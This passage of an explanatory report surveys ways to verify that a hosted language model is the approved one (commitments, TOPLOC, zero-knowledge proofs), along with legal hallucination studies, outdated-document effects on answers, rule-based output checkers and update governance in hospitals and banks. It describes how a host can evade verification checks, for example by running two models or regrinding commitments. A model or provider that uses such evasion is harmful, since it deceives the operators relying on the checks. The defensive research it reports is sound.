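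Liu's remedy is to make the host commit to its records before the verifier chooses which ones to inspect. For each token, a program called a sparse autoencoder translates the internal values at one layer into a long list of features, and the host keeps the 32 strongest. The host arranges these records in a Merkle tree and publishes the top hash with the answer. The verifier then names the positions it wants to see. The host must reveal records that match the published hash, and the verifier compares them with reference values for the approved model.

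Liu tested both approaches against 11 substitutes. The commitment caught all 11, and the SVIP-style check caught none. The check was bound to miss them because the host always returned evidence from the genuine model, so the experiment illustrates the flaw but doesn't measure how often hosts exploit it. The commitment took 224 bytes per request and added 18.5% to the computing time when the server handled one request at a time, but at most 2.1% when it handled 32 together.

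A host can still run both models, send the customer the cheaper model's answer, and commit to values from the approved one. On Liu's server this took 97% as long as serving honestly, which should deter a host that wants to cut costs but not one that wants to change the answer. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters. The reference values come from 96 fixed prompts on subjects such as arithmetic and grammar, and a legal memo may activate quite different features. Before relying on the check, a law firm would need to know how memos from the approved model score.

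### Proofs that need no copy of the weights

Cryptographic proofs let someone check a computation without repeating it. A simple check on matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's work, illustrates this. Suppose a server claims that *Y* = *WX*, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and columns. Recomputing *WX* in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers. A verifier can instead pick a random vector *r* and compare *Yr* with *W*(*Xr*), which takes three million. If *Y* is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ.

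That check requires access to the matrices. In a cryptographic proof, the provider instead publishes a commitment to the weights and answers random challenges about the computation. If the computation was wrong, the provider has only a negligible chance of answering them all correctly. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about the weights, so a provider could use one for a closed model.

These proofs used to be far too slow for long answers. In 2025, Ong and colleagues estimated that an earlier system, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. They multiplied the time for one pass through the model by the number of tokens, but newer systems prove a whole sequence at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B for 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. The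 proof was 134.8 MiB, and a verifier without the weights could check it in 19 seconds on one processor core. A sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds to prove. Depending on the model and length, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

Proving time depends heavily on the hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a different system, running on 32 processor threads without a graphics processor, took about 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards.

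Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model, so the system suits open-weight models. He says a rival system from Anthropic, FlashProve, hides the weights. It has proved computations by Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. At the speed he gives, proving a batch of 24 passages of 1,024 tokens would take nearly four minutes on one H100 processor. By default, each proof covers only the token that follows the passage. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard, and neither mode checks random sampling.

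An operator should also ask which model the proof covers. These systems prove statements about whole numbers, while language models normally compute with rounded decimals, so the provider has to convert the model and serve that version. Sable's converted version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Two other converted models scored within two percentage points of their originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A hospital would still be using a different model from the one it tested in January, so it should test and approve the converted version.

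A provider can reduce the work by proving only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) split a run of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters into 163 pieces. The provider committed to the values at every boundary, then proved the two end pieces and three others chosen at random. This took 1,259 seconds on a machine without a graphics processor. If one of the 161 pieces between the ends was wrong, the chance of checking it was 3 in 161, or 1.9%. Reaching 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. The random choice must also come from outside the provider, after it has committed. Otherwise the provider can keep altering its commitment until the choice misses the faulty piece, and on a small model each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

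*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster compromise that checks the values along one path through the network. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, committing to the whole computation took 5.8 milliseconds, while proving it with zkLLM took 388 seconds. The verifier holds only a commitment to the weights, but each proof reveals the weights on the path, which is a problem if they are secret.

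### The methods compared

| Method | Who must hold the weights | Added cost | What it proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Provider and verifier | One pass for the verifier; nothing for the provider | The tokens are what the approved model would have chosen, within numerical noise | A known seed and sampling procedure, and enough tokens |
| TOPLOC | Provider and verifier | 258 bytes per 32 tokens; one pass for the verifier | The approved model processed this text | The provider chose the tokens honestly, and any change shows in the last layer |
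| TensorCommitments | Provider and verifier | About 1% for the provider; milliseconds for the verifier | The checked values follow from the approved weights, within a tolerance | An honest setup, and checks that reach the altered layers |
| Liu's commitment | Provider, and whoever computes the reference values | 2.1% to 18.5%, depending on server load | The provider fixed its evidence before the check, and it resembles the approved model's | Running both models is not worth the expense |
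| Sable | Provider | 41 to 50 times the original computing time | Every token follows exactly from the committed whole-number model | Sound cryptography, and a commitment to the approved model |
| FlashProve | Provider | Nearly four minutes for 24 passages | By default, one token follows from the committed model; the weights stay hidden | As for Sable |

### A 2,000-token legal memo

Suppose a law firm's assistant runs an open-weight model on a third party's machines and writes a memo of 2,000 tokens. TOPLOC would produce 63 records of 258 bytes each for the memo, about 16 kB in total. For an 8-billion-parameter model, storing the complete last layer for every token would take about 16 MB. The firm could easily file the 16 kB of records with the memo, but it would need the model to check them.

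To check that the approved model produced an answer, the firm needs a copy of the weights and a suitable graphics processor. In Baser and colleagues' test with a 13-billion-parameter model, TOPLOC's verifier used 71 GB of graphics memory. The firm also needs everything the model read, including the system prompt, the retrieved cases and the client's facts. Anyone else it hires to do the check will see confidential client documents. The check covers the model's original output, so the firm has to save that text before other software adds a disclaimer or removes a citation.

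If the firm had set the seed, the same memo would be long enough for Token-DiFR to detect 4-bit compression, though perhaps not a compressed cache. With a Sable proof, the verifier would not need to hold the weights. If the model had read 14,000 tokens of case law before writing the memo, the proof would take six to seven minutes. That delay is acceptable for a memo that an associate will spend an hour reviewing, but not for a doctor waiting to prescribe.

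### Closed models and independent auditors

An operator that calls a closed model can rarely use any of these methods without the provider's help. It doesn't have the weights it would need to rerun the model or check TOPLOC's records, and it can't compute the reference values for Liu's method. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the problem, but only the provider can produce one. If the law firm's memo came from a closed model, the firm could keep a TOPLOC file for years without being able to check it.

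An independent auditor with a copy of the weights could do the checking for many operators.

1. The provider gives the auditor the weights, and the auditor records their hash.
2. The provider returns a seed and a fingerprint with every answer, and the operator saves them with the full input and output.
3. The operator later sends the auditor a random sample of answers, along with any that are in dispute.
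4. The auditor reruns the model and reports whether each answer passes.

The operator chooses which answers to check after receiving them, so the provider can't use the approved model only for the sample. If the provider used a cheaper model for 10% of answers, and the auditor's check always detected these, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. The sample would give only statistical evidence about the remaining answers, but the operator could submit any of them for checking later, as long as the auditor still had that version of the weights.

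An auditor without the weights can only test statistically whether the right model is answering. The method that Zhang and colleagues propose assumes such an auditor and deliberately treats a compressed copy as the same model. An auditor with the weights could detect the compression and also confirm that the January and November models were identical.

Providers will be reluctant to hand over weights that were expensive to train. An auditor could instead inspect them once on the provider's premises and certify the commitment that later zero-knowledge proofs refer to. The auditor must be independent because, as Lim and Yong note, a commitment identifies particular weights, not a product name. A provider could otherwise commit to a cheaper model from the start and still produce valid proofs. Hardware attestation is another option, if the attested program signs each answer with a key that never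 leaves its protected memory.

A proof can be valid even when the answer is wrong. If the approved model invents a court case, the memo that cites it will pass Token-DiFR, TOPLOC and Sable, because the approved model wrote the citation. The proof helps the firm trace the mistake by ruling out a substituted model, but it is not evidence that the case exists.

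## Why an unchanged system can still give wrong answers

Keeping an approved system unchanged also keeps the mistakes it made when the operator tested it, such as citing a case that no court ever decided.

Language models invent citations because they compose them like any other text, and a plausible case name, volume number and court need not belong to a real case. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites Kalai and colleagues, who argue that models also do this because training and evaluation reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. But suppose a wrong citation is ten times as bad for a lawyer as looking up an authority that turns out to be right. She should then want the tool to answer only when it is more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure.

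### Invented and misdescribed cases

Legal publishers try to keep a model from making things up by having it search a library of real cases before it answers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 legal questions to three commercial tools of this kind and to GPT-4, and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it gave incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. The commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Westlaw's hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two and answered only 42% of the questions accurately. These rates describe the products as they were two years ago, and the publishers have had time to improve them since.

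A newer test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), uses 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law, such as whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefits. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%.

Westlaw's product found 91% of the real laws but also made 596 false reports. Lexis+ AI made only 97 false reports but missed 71% of the real laws. Missed laws are worse for an associate who checks the output by opening its citations, because the output includes no citation for them.

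These scores may be somewhat unfair to the publishers. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it. They also compared both products with STARA, a tool that some of them had helped to build, which scored 83%. When they checked STARA's apparent errors, they found that many came from omissions in the government's answer key, and correcting for these raised STARA's score to 92%. They did not make the same correction for the commercial tools.

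Invented citations did not steadily decline over eight generations of ChatGPT models, a finding Demir cites from Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) in *Who Checks the Citations?*. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

On 19 October 2026, Damien Charlotin's public database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The count is a poor measure of the rate per filing, because more lawyers now use these tools and the database includes only errors that someone noticed. It does show that the problem affects lawyers as well as people who represent themselves. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) mentions hallucinations in filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026.

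In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 for briefs full of invented quotations. He had used ChatGPT to improve his drafts and had not read the results before filing them. The risk remains with specialist tools. A federal court in New York, in *Mercante v. Tarzia* in October 2026, reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

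### Checking a citation against a trusted source

The simplest remedy is a program that looks up every citation in a database of court opinions. It can confirm that the case exists, that the names and court match, and that any quoted words appear in the opinion. If the database is complete and the program reads the citation correctly, it will detect any invented case.

A real case can still be the wrong authority. In 933 of the matters in Charlotin's database, or 42%, a filing cited a real authority for something it does not support. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tools might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case, but "the case does not say what the AI assistant said it said". *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated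 as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) lists other things that confirming a case exists does not establish, including whether it comes from the right jurisdiction and was good law on the relevant date.

Checking whether a source supports an answer requires something that can read the source. Demir tested whether models notice when the right authority is missing. He used the 5,314 test passages of CaseHOLD, a dataset drawn from US court opinions. For each passage, the model has to choose which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) belongs to the case the passage cites. Demir added the option "none of these" to every passage, and in 1,670 of them he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. When no holding was correct, six ordinary language models still picked a holding 38% to 86% of the time.

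Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of those cases, but it also rejected 26% of the passages that did have a correct holding. Combining a language model with a decision model worked better. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong citation on 18.4% of passages. When he accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, this fell to 9.4%, and the share of correct answers hardly changed. But 12.7% of passages went to a person unnecessarily, up from 3.0%.

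Demir removed the right answer from nearly a third of the passages, so these rates do not predict how often a law firm's tool will err. The second model cannot guarantee correct answers, since both models can make the same mistake, but it helps lawyers focus on the citations most likely to be wrong.

### Numbers in a credit assessment

A bank's credit assessment depends on copying figures correctly and comparing them correctly with limits. Suppose the lending manual requires a borrower's income to be at least 1.25 times its debt payments, and the borrower's ratio is 1.3. A model that treats the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers will rank 1.25 above 1.3, because 25 is more than 3, and report that the borrower fails.

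In *RvLLM*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 100 comparisons of this sort, which they generated to make mistakes likely. Their results imply that GPT-4.1 got 2 wrong, DeepSeek-V3 26 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite at least 44. The questions contained no loan files or company accounts, and newer models have replaced all three, so these are not error rates for a bank's assistant today. The differences between models are still a reason for the bank to test its own model on its own kind of figures. Having ordinary software do the comparison and leaving only the wording to the model would be safer still.

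### Rules written by domain experts

RvLLM, which Ferrando described as one way to monitor a model's answers, lets experts state requirements that a program then checks. They write the rules in a language called ESL. Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, this must follow", and each condition has a plain-language description. One example comes from Singapore's railway regulations, which forbid chewing gum on railway premises:

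InRailway(*x*) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(*x*).

The symbol ¬ means "not", so the rule is that a person *x* on railway premises does not chew gum. The check has four steps.

1. A language model, called the perception agent, reads the text and decides which conditions are true. In a story about Alex chewing gum on a train, it records that Alex is on railway premises and that Alex is chewing gum.
2. The program puts Alex's name into the rule in place of *x*.
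3. It draws every conclusion that the rules allow. Here it concludes that Alex is not chewing gum, which contradicts the record, so it reports a violation.
4. If a conclusion is new instead of contradictory, the program asks the model being checked whether it agrees.

The fourth step detects number errors. For example, a model may output that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. One rule is that multiplying both sides by a positive number preserves their order, so multiplying by 10 implies that 151.2 is greater than 152. The program prompts the model to check this second comparison, and a "no" contradicts the first output. RvLLM missed at most three wrong comparisons for any model it could check. It could not check the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which failed to extract the conditions in any of the 100 cases. The check detects only contradictions, so a model that is consistently wrong will pass.

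For the railway test, a researcher spent three days turning 31 of the 53 regulations into rules. The models then looked for violations in 304 short scenarios, with and without RvLLM. DeepSeek-V3's detection rate rose from 78.3% to 94.0% with RvLLM, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 37.0% to 87.2%. Zhang and colleagues counted a violation as found if either the model or RvLLM reported it, so adding RvLLM could not lower the detection rate or the number of false alarms. Gemini alone raised no false alarms, but with RvLLM it correctly judged only 82.6% of the scenarios that contained no violation. There were only 24 such scenarios, so the drop amounts to about four of them.

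The third test used 40 exam questions on solving inequalities. Even with the better perception agent, RvLLM detected at most 52.2% of any model's wrong solutions, largely because the written rules did not cover many of the mistakes.

A hospital could write a rule for its own assistant:

OnWarfarin(*x*) ∧ AddsClarithromycin(*x*) ⇒ WarnsOfBleeding(*answer*).

(The symbol ∧ means "and".) This rule would detect a missing warning, and its logic is certain once the conditions are right. But the perception agent is itself a language model and may misread "Coumadin", a brand name for warfarin. The rule also does not cover any pair of drugs that no pharmacist thought to include.

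### Exact checks combined with checks of meaning

Much of what professionals write does not fit rules of this kind. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) combine logic with a looser comparison of meaning. They built HAIMEDA, a system that helps assessors write reports on damaged medical devices.

HAIMEDA calls the model only if a logical check finds enough information. For a description of damage, the check requires either the device's type, serial number and category, or its category, a description of the damage and the party involved. A bank could similarly refuse to draft an assessment until the file contained either audited accounts or several years of tax returns.

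After the model writes, the software compares dates, identifiers and amounts exactly with the source material, ignoring differences in format, so 2024-11-03 matches 03.11.2024. It compares ordinary sentences by their embeddings. It then shows the assessor any unresolved problems to correct.

HAIMEDA detected over 83% of hallucinated details such as dates and identifiers, and 72% of fabricated statements in free text. The exact comparison used for details can miss errors because the software must first recognise that a piece of text is a date or a serial number. Even a perfect match shows only that the value appears in the file, so a loan assessment that gives last year's profit as this year's could pass. Comparing sentences by their embeddings is weaker still, because "The borrower can meet its payments" and "The borrower cannot meet its payments" share most of their words and may have similar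 embeddings.

### Retrieval that favours superseded medicine

An answer can match its source and still be wrong because the source is out of date. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic*, an essay by Alex Knapp, describes how this could happen after a medical reversal. Retrieval software commonly ranks papers by how closely their wording and meaning match the question, and an old paper can match as well as a new one. For years, doctors opened blocked coronary arteries in patients with stable angina, a predictable form of chest pain. The COURAGE trial then challenged the practice, but a search in the next few years would still have found more papers for the procedure than against it.

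Knapp supports this by claiming that contradictory documents cut accuracy by up to 20%, but the study she cites did not measure accuracy. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, gave five models research abstracts and asked them standard questions about medicines. They scored the answers mainly by how closely the wording or meaning matched official Australian leaflets. They report that word overlap fell by 18.2% on average when they replaced the most relevant abstracts with the most contradictory ones, but the scores in their table give a fall of about 12%.

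Most of that fall may have nothing to do with contradiction, because overlap was still about 9% lower when the researchers chose the *least* contradictory abstracts than when they chose the most relevant ones. They also balanced the abstracts across publication years, so the study could not test whether old papers have more influence on answers when they outnumber new ones.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance or law had changed. When a model answered a question correctly without any documents, they asked it again with one genuine but outdated document. This overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When they also instructed the models to follow the document if it conflicted with the models' own knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. In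 a separate test, one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5, a stronger model, had got right.

The hospital's approved prompt tells its assistant to answer only from the documents supplied, which is close to the instruction that made matters worse. But removing the documents would be a poor remedy. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, giving models a current German guideline on oral surgery cut hallucinated content from 42% to 4%, according to an automated judge. Models also retain outdated medical knowledge. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) used 512 questions whose answers had changed over the years, and eight models did better on the older answers.

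It is better to mark documents clearly. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old evidence but dated the question either before or after the guidance changed. Changing the date alone made little difference. When the text also stated when the evidence stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when a sentence gave this information and in all 50 when a small table did, though smaller models improved less. The models had only two answers to choose from, which is easier than writing advice. Still, a hospital could add an end date to each superseded guideline or remove it from the collection.

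Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking newer documents higher when a search returned two outdated documents and one current one. This reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the documents' dates were accurate, but it could favour the outdated evidence when the dates were wrong.

A model can give wrong advice even when it has the right document. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each of 1,709 revisions. GPT-5 judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and applied the revision in full.

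| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Applied it in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

An answer might recommend a new treatment without saying which patients should have it. Some of these omissions are minor. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, a sample that overrepresented difficult cases, and found that 61 of the 144 incomplete ones were clinically wrong. Telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence reduced how often it kept outdated content, from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not significantly increase how often it applied the revision in full.

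### Clinical rules with a mathematical proof

A hospital can avoid relying on the model for some decisions by writing them as explicit rules and proving that the rules are safe. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) does this with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver looks for a patient for whom the rules would lead to a forbidden result. If it establishes that no such patient exists, this proves the rules safe in that respect for every possible input, not only those tested.

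One example is an American guideline for babies aged 8 to 60 days who have a fever but look well. A baby with a high-risk test result must not go home. The solver proved that a faithful version of the rules met this requirement for all 1,696 combinations of age and test results. The researchers then left out one criterion, a high count of neutrophils (a type of white blood cell), as someone might when copying the guideline. The solver immediately found a counterexample, a 22-day-old with a high neutrophil count whom the altered rules would have sent home.

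On a benchmark of 832 rule sets, the solver found all 612 violations and raised no false alarms. Testing each set with 1,000 random inputs found 569 of them. A leading language model also found all 612, but there is no proof that it would find every violation in other rule sets.

The paper describes its guarantee as "conditional on the specification". If the hospital's definition of safety omits the neutrophil count as well, the solver will prove that the faulty rules are safe. The proof also covers only what happens after a person or program has turned the patient's notes into numbers. If a language model records a temperature of 38.9°C as 37.9°C, the baby no longer meets the guideline's temperature criterion, and the hospital may send the baby home even though the rules are correct. The proof does not cover any advice the model writes in its own words.

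### Whether a professional will catch the error

Operators often treat the person who makes the decision as the final safeguard, which assumes that this person will examine the advice closely and that any error will then be visible. They have a reasonable argument for doing so. A doctor, for example, has training that the software's checks lack, can talk to the patient, and answers for the result, so she has both the ability and the motive to notice bad advice.

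Three experienced physicians also checked 30 rule sets from the solver study, working independently and knowing they were looking for faults. By majority vote, they found 16 of 20 violations and raised one false alarm. They found every violation that involved up to three conditions, but only one of the four that involved six. The physicians agreed only weakly with one another. With only 20 violations, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Auditing rules is also a different task from reading an assistant's answers.

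Suppose a hospital asks its assistant 300 questions a day and 5% of the answers are wrong. If doctors catch 80% of the errors, they catch 12 of the 15 wrong answers each day. The other three influence care, which adds up to about 1,100 a year. Human review would be the most effective check the hospital has, but it would not guarantee that every error is caught.

In practice, reviewers may do worse than the panel because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion with less scrutiny than it deserves. The physicians on the panel had no suggestion to accept, whereas a doctor using an assistant sees a confidently worded answer before forming her own view, and most of the answers she has checked before were right. The admission in *Mercante v. Tarzia* fits this pattern, since the author could have checked the propositions but did not.

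Motivated experts can also miss errors on their own. The opposing lawyers in *Noland* had every reason to look for weaknesses in the briefs, but they did not alert the court to the invented quotations, and the court refused to award them their fees. Government attorneys spend more than six months a year compiling the answer key used in Afane and colleagues' test, yet they had overlooked programmes in several states.

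An operator can measure how many errors its reviewers catch instead of assuming a rate. The hospital could put 50 practice cases through the ordinary screen, ten of them with a planted error such as a missing drug interaction, and count how many errors the doctors report. It could also ask doctors to write down their own decision before the system's answer appears, at least for high-risk drugs. This uses some of the time the hospital hoped to save, so it makes sense only where a missed error would do serious harm.

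### What lawyers must verify

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and states and courts set the binding rules. Under the opinion, how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. She must make sure the citations in any court filing are accurate, and she must correct any errors.

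Later rules are becoming more explicit. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Public comment closed in August 2026, and the proposal was awaiting adoption in October. In June 2026, the Supreme Court of Texas preliminarily approved rules under which anyone who signs a filing vouches that its citations, quotations and holdings are genuine. Demir reads *Noland* as requiring lawyers to read and verify every authority they cite, whatever its source.

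For an associate with an AI-written memo, this means several steps.

1. She opens each case in a legal database, not in the assistant that supplied it.
2. She reads enough of the opinion to see that it supports the sentence in the memo, and compares every quotation with the original.
3. She checks that the case comes from a court whose decisions matter here, and that no later decision has overruled it.
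4. She searches for cases on the other side, which the assistant may have missed.

If the memo cites 12 cases and each takes ten minutes, the first three steps take two hours. She can use a second model to decide which cases to read first, but she still has to read the rest. *Noland* shows the danger of relying on software alone, because the lawyer there had used other AI programs to check his briefs for errors.

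Opinion 512 allows less checking for some internal work. A lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if she has already checked its summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. Her test applies only to the model she tested, so if the provider later replaces it, she has to test the tool again or read the contracts herself.

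## Deciding when a changed system may be used

The supplier of a tool that an operator has tested will eventually offer a newer version. If the operator refuses the update, the test results remain valid, but the tool keeps its faults and its knowledge gets older. If the operator accepts it, the tool may be better, but the operator will know less about it.

Refusing updates can be the less safe choice. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), a study of how often manufacturers update AI medical devices, points out that unchanging models can also endanger patients. Anthropic's dropped-token fault shows the risks of both accepting and refusing updates. An update introduced the fault in late August 2025. If operators could have frozen the serving software, one that did so in July would never have had the fault, but one that did so at the start of September would have kept it after Anthropic's fix.

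No general policy of freezing or updating gets both cases right, so the operator has to decide about each change separately.

### What makes a change authorised

A change is authorised if someone entitled to approve it did so before it took effect, based on evidence about the changed system, and with a way to undo the change or stop using the system.

The person who wants a change should not approve it, a principle Clark and Wilson call separation of duties. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US bank supervisors issued jointly in April 2026, adds that reviewers need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get things changed. A junior pharmacist who cannot realistically refuse her manager's edit to the prompt is a poor choice to approve it, even though she did not propose it.

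The evidence should cover more than the part that changed. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes Hyperscribe, an agent inside an electronic health record. Its developers get ideas for changes from clinicians' feedback, technical monitoring and running costs, and test every candidate version on the full benchmark before release. A change made only to save money therefore has to pass the same clinical tests as any other. This is sensible because small changes can have unexpected effects, as Anthropic's limit on answer length did.

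Restoring an earlier version of a system is harder to arrange than it sounds. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposal for governing clinical software, keeps its policies and specifications in a registry with a change log and a means of restoring earlier versions. However, restoring an old version conflicts with the rule that a start-up check should reject any manifest below a minimum version number. The hospital can resolve this by signing a new manifest, with a higher version number, that lists the old components. It should restore the model and prompt together if it changed them together, since a prompt written for one model may work badly with another. If the old version has a dangerous fault, or the provider has retired it, the only fallback is to switch off the assistant and use the ordinary interaction database.

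After an approved change, the operator also needs a new baseline. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) lists seven steps for an update: propose, validate, simulate, approve, apply, anchor and monitor. The anchor step makes the new version the fixed reference for later audits. Without it, a hospital that compares the system's answers each week with those from January would keep getting alarms about a change it had approved.

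Putting every corrected comma through a committee would be a waste of time, so the hospital could set different rules for different changes:

| Change | Who approves it | Evidence | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly release of drug monographs | A pharmacist, under a standing approval | The publisher's signature, and test questions on the drugs whose entries changed | The previous release, unless it contains withdrawn advice |
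| Edit to the system prompt | A senior pharmacist who did not write it | The full test set | The previous prompt |
| New model version | The committee responsible for medicines | The full test set and fresh cases | The old version until it retires, then the interaction database |
| Urgent repair | The senior clinician on call | A short test first, the full set within days | Switching the assistant off |

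The standing approval for monographs is the riskiest entry, because the hospital approves the contents before anyone has written them. It is reasonable only because doctors would otherwise get outdated dosing information until a committee met.

### The FDA's plan for changes to medical devices

Medical device regulators face the same choice on behalf of everyone who uses a product. Once a regulator has found a version safe and effective, it can authorise only that version, or it can also let the manufacturer sell later versions that nobody has yet examined. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls this "the update problem".

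The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has chosen a middle course, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its intended changes when it applies to sell the device, and the agency reviews them before they are made. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), an earlier version of the framework had two elements, a statement of the expected changes and a protocol for making them safely. The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 recommends that a plan have three parts.

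1. The description of modifications lists each planned change specifically enough for the FDA to review it. For example, the manufacturer might plan to retrain the software on traces from a new brand of monitor.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers the new data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update reaches users.
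3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. Two updates that are each harmless might interact badly.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) notes that the manufacturer must follow the procedure described in the plan and the device must remain safe and effective. A change outside the plan may need a new review. Submitting a plan is optional, although *ClinGuard* presents it as an FDA requirement. A manufacturer may instead apply for each significant change.

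The plan suits a manufacturer that trains its own model. A company that builds a device on another company's language model would find such a plan much harder to write, because it can't describe in advance how its supplier will retrain the model and can't set rules for data it will never see. It could commit to testing each new version before switching to it, but it would need the supplier to keep the old version running in the meantime.

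### Language-model tools that are not devices

Many of the tools that doctors type questions into need no such plan, because US law does not treat them as devices. The FDA's decision-support guidance interprets four conditions, and software has to meet all of them to fall outside the device rules:

- It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a guideline.
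- It supports a health professional's decision, not a patient's.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation.

The agency also relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation when it revised the guidance in January 2026. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

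The hospital's drug-interaction assistant probably does not count as a device, since it works from text, answers doctors, and shows the passage behind each warning. It would probably become one if it also read heart traces or advised patients directly. An update could also make it a device if the new version gave warnings without the supporting passages, because doctors could no longer review their basis.

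The FDA does not review the original or any later version of a tool that qualifies as exempt, so the hospital's own approval may be the only independent check on a change.

### AEGIS

A hospital that writes its own rules could borrow from AEGIS, a framework from Sweden's Karolinska Institutet for deciding on updates to medical AI. The researchers published it in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 October 2026, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*. Farhad Abtahi, the study's corresponding author, told the site that most AI medical devices are "locked" after approval, so every improvement requires retraining and validation. Even a change meant to make a model more accurate can affect its other properties.

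AEGIS combines three kinds of work: adding new data and retraining, monitoring performance, and applying rules that the developers set in advance. The rules lead to one of four decisions about a new version:

- approve it;
- approve it with conditions;
- refer it for clinical review;
- reject it.

A separate alarm warns when the version already in use is failing. This is the most useful part of the design, because a process that only compared the old and new versions would pick the better one and might never reveal that both were unsafe. If a new version is rejected because it misses too many interactions involving kidney disease, the hospital can keep using the old one unless the alarm is sounding. In that case neither version is fit for use, and the hospital should switch to its ordinary database.

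Conditional approval also suits language models, because their weaknesses are often concentrated in certain tasks. The hospital could approve the new version for adults with normal kidney function and rely on the old version or a pharmacist for everyone else. But it would need software that enforces the condition, since a busy doctor will not remember which patients the approval covers.

The hospital couldn't adopt the retraining part of AEGIS for a model it rents. It could still use the four decisions and the alarm by treating a provider's new release as the retrained model.

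### What US bank supervisors now expect

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, the guidance under which American banks managed their models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. They also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

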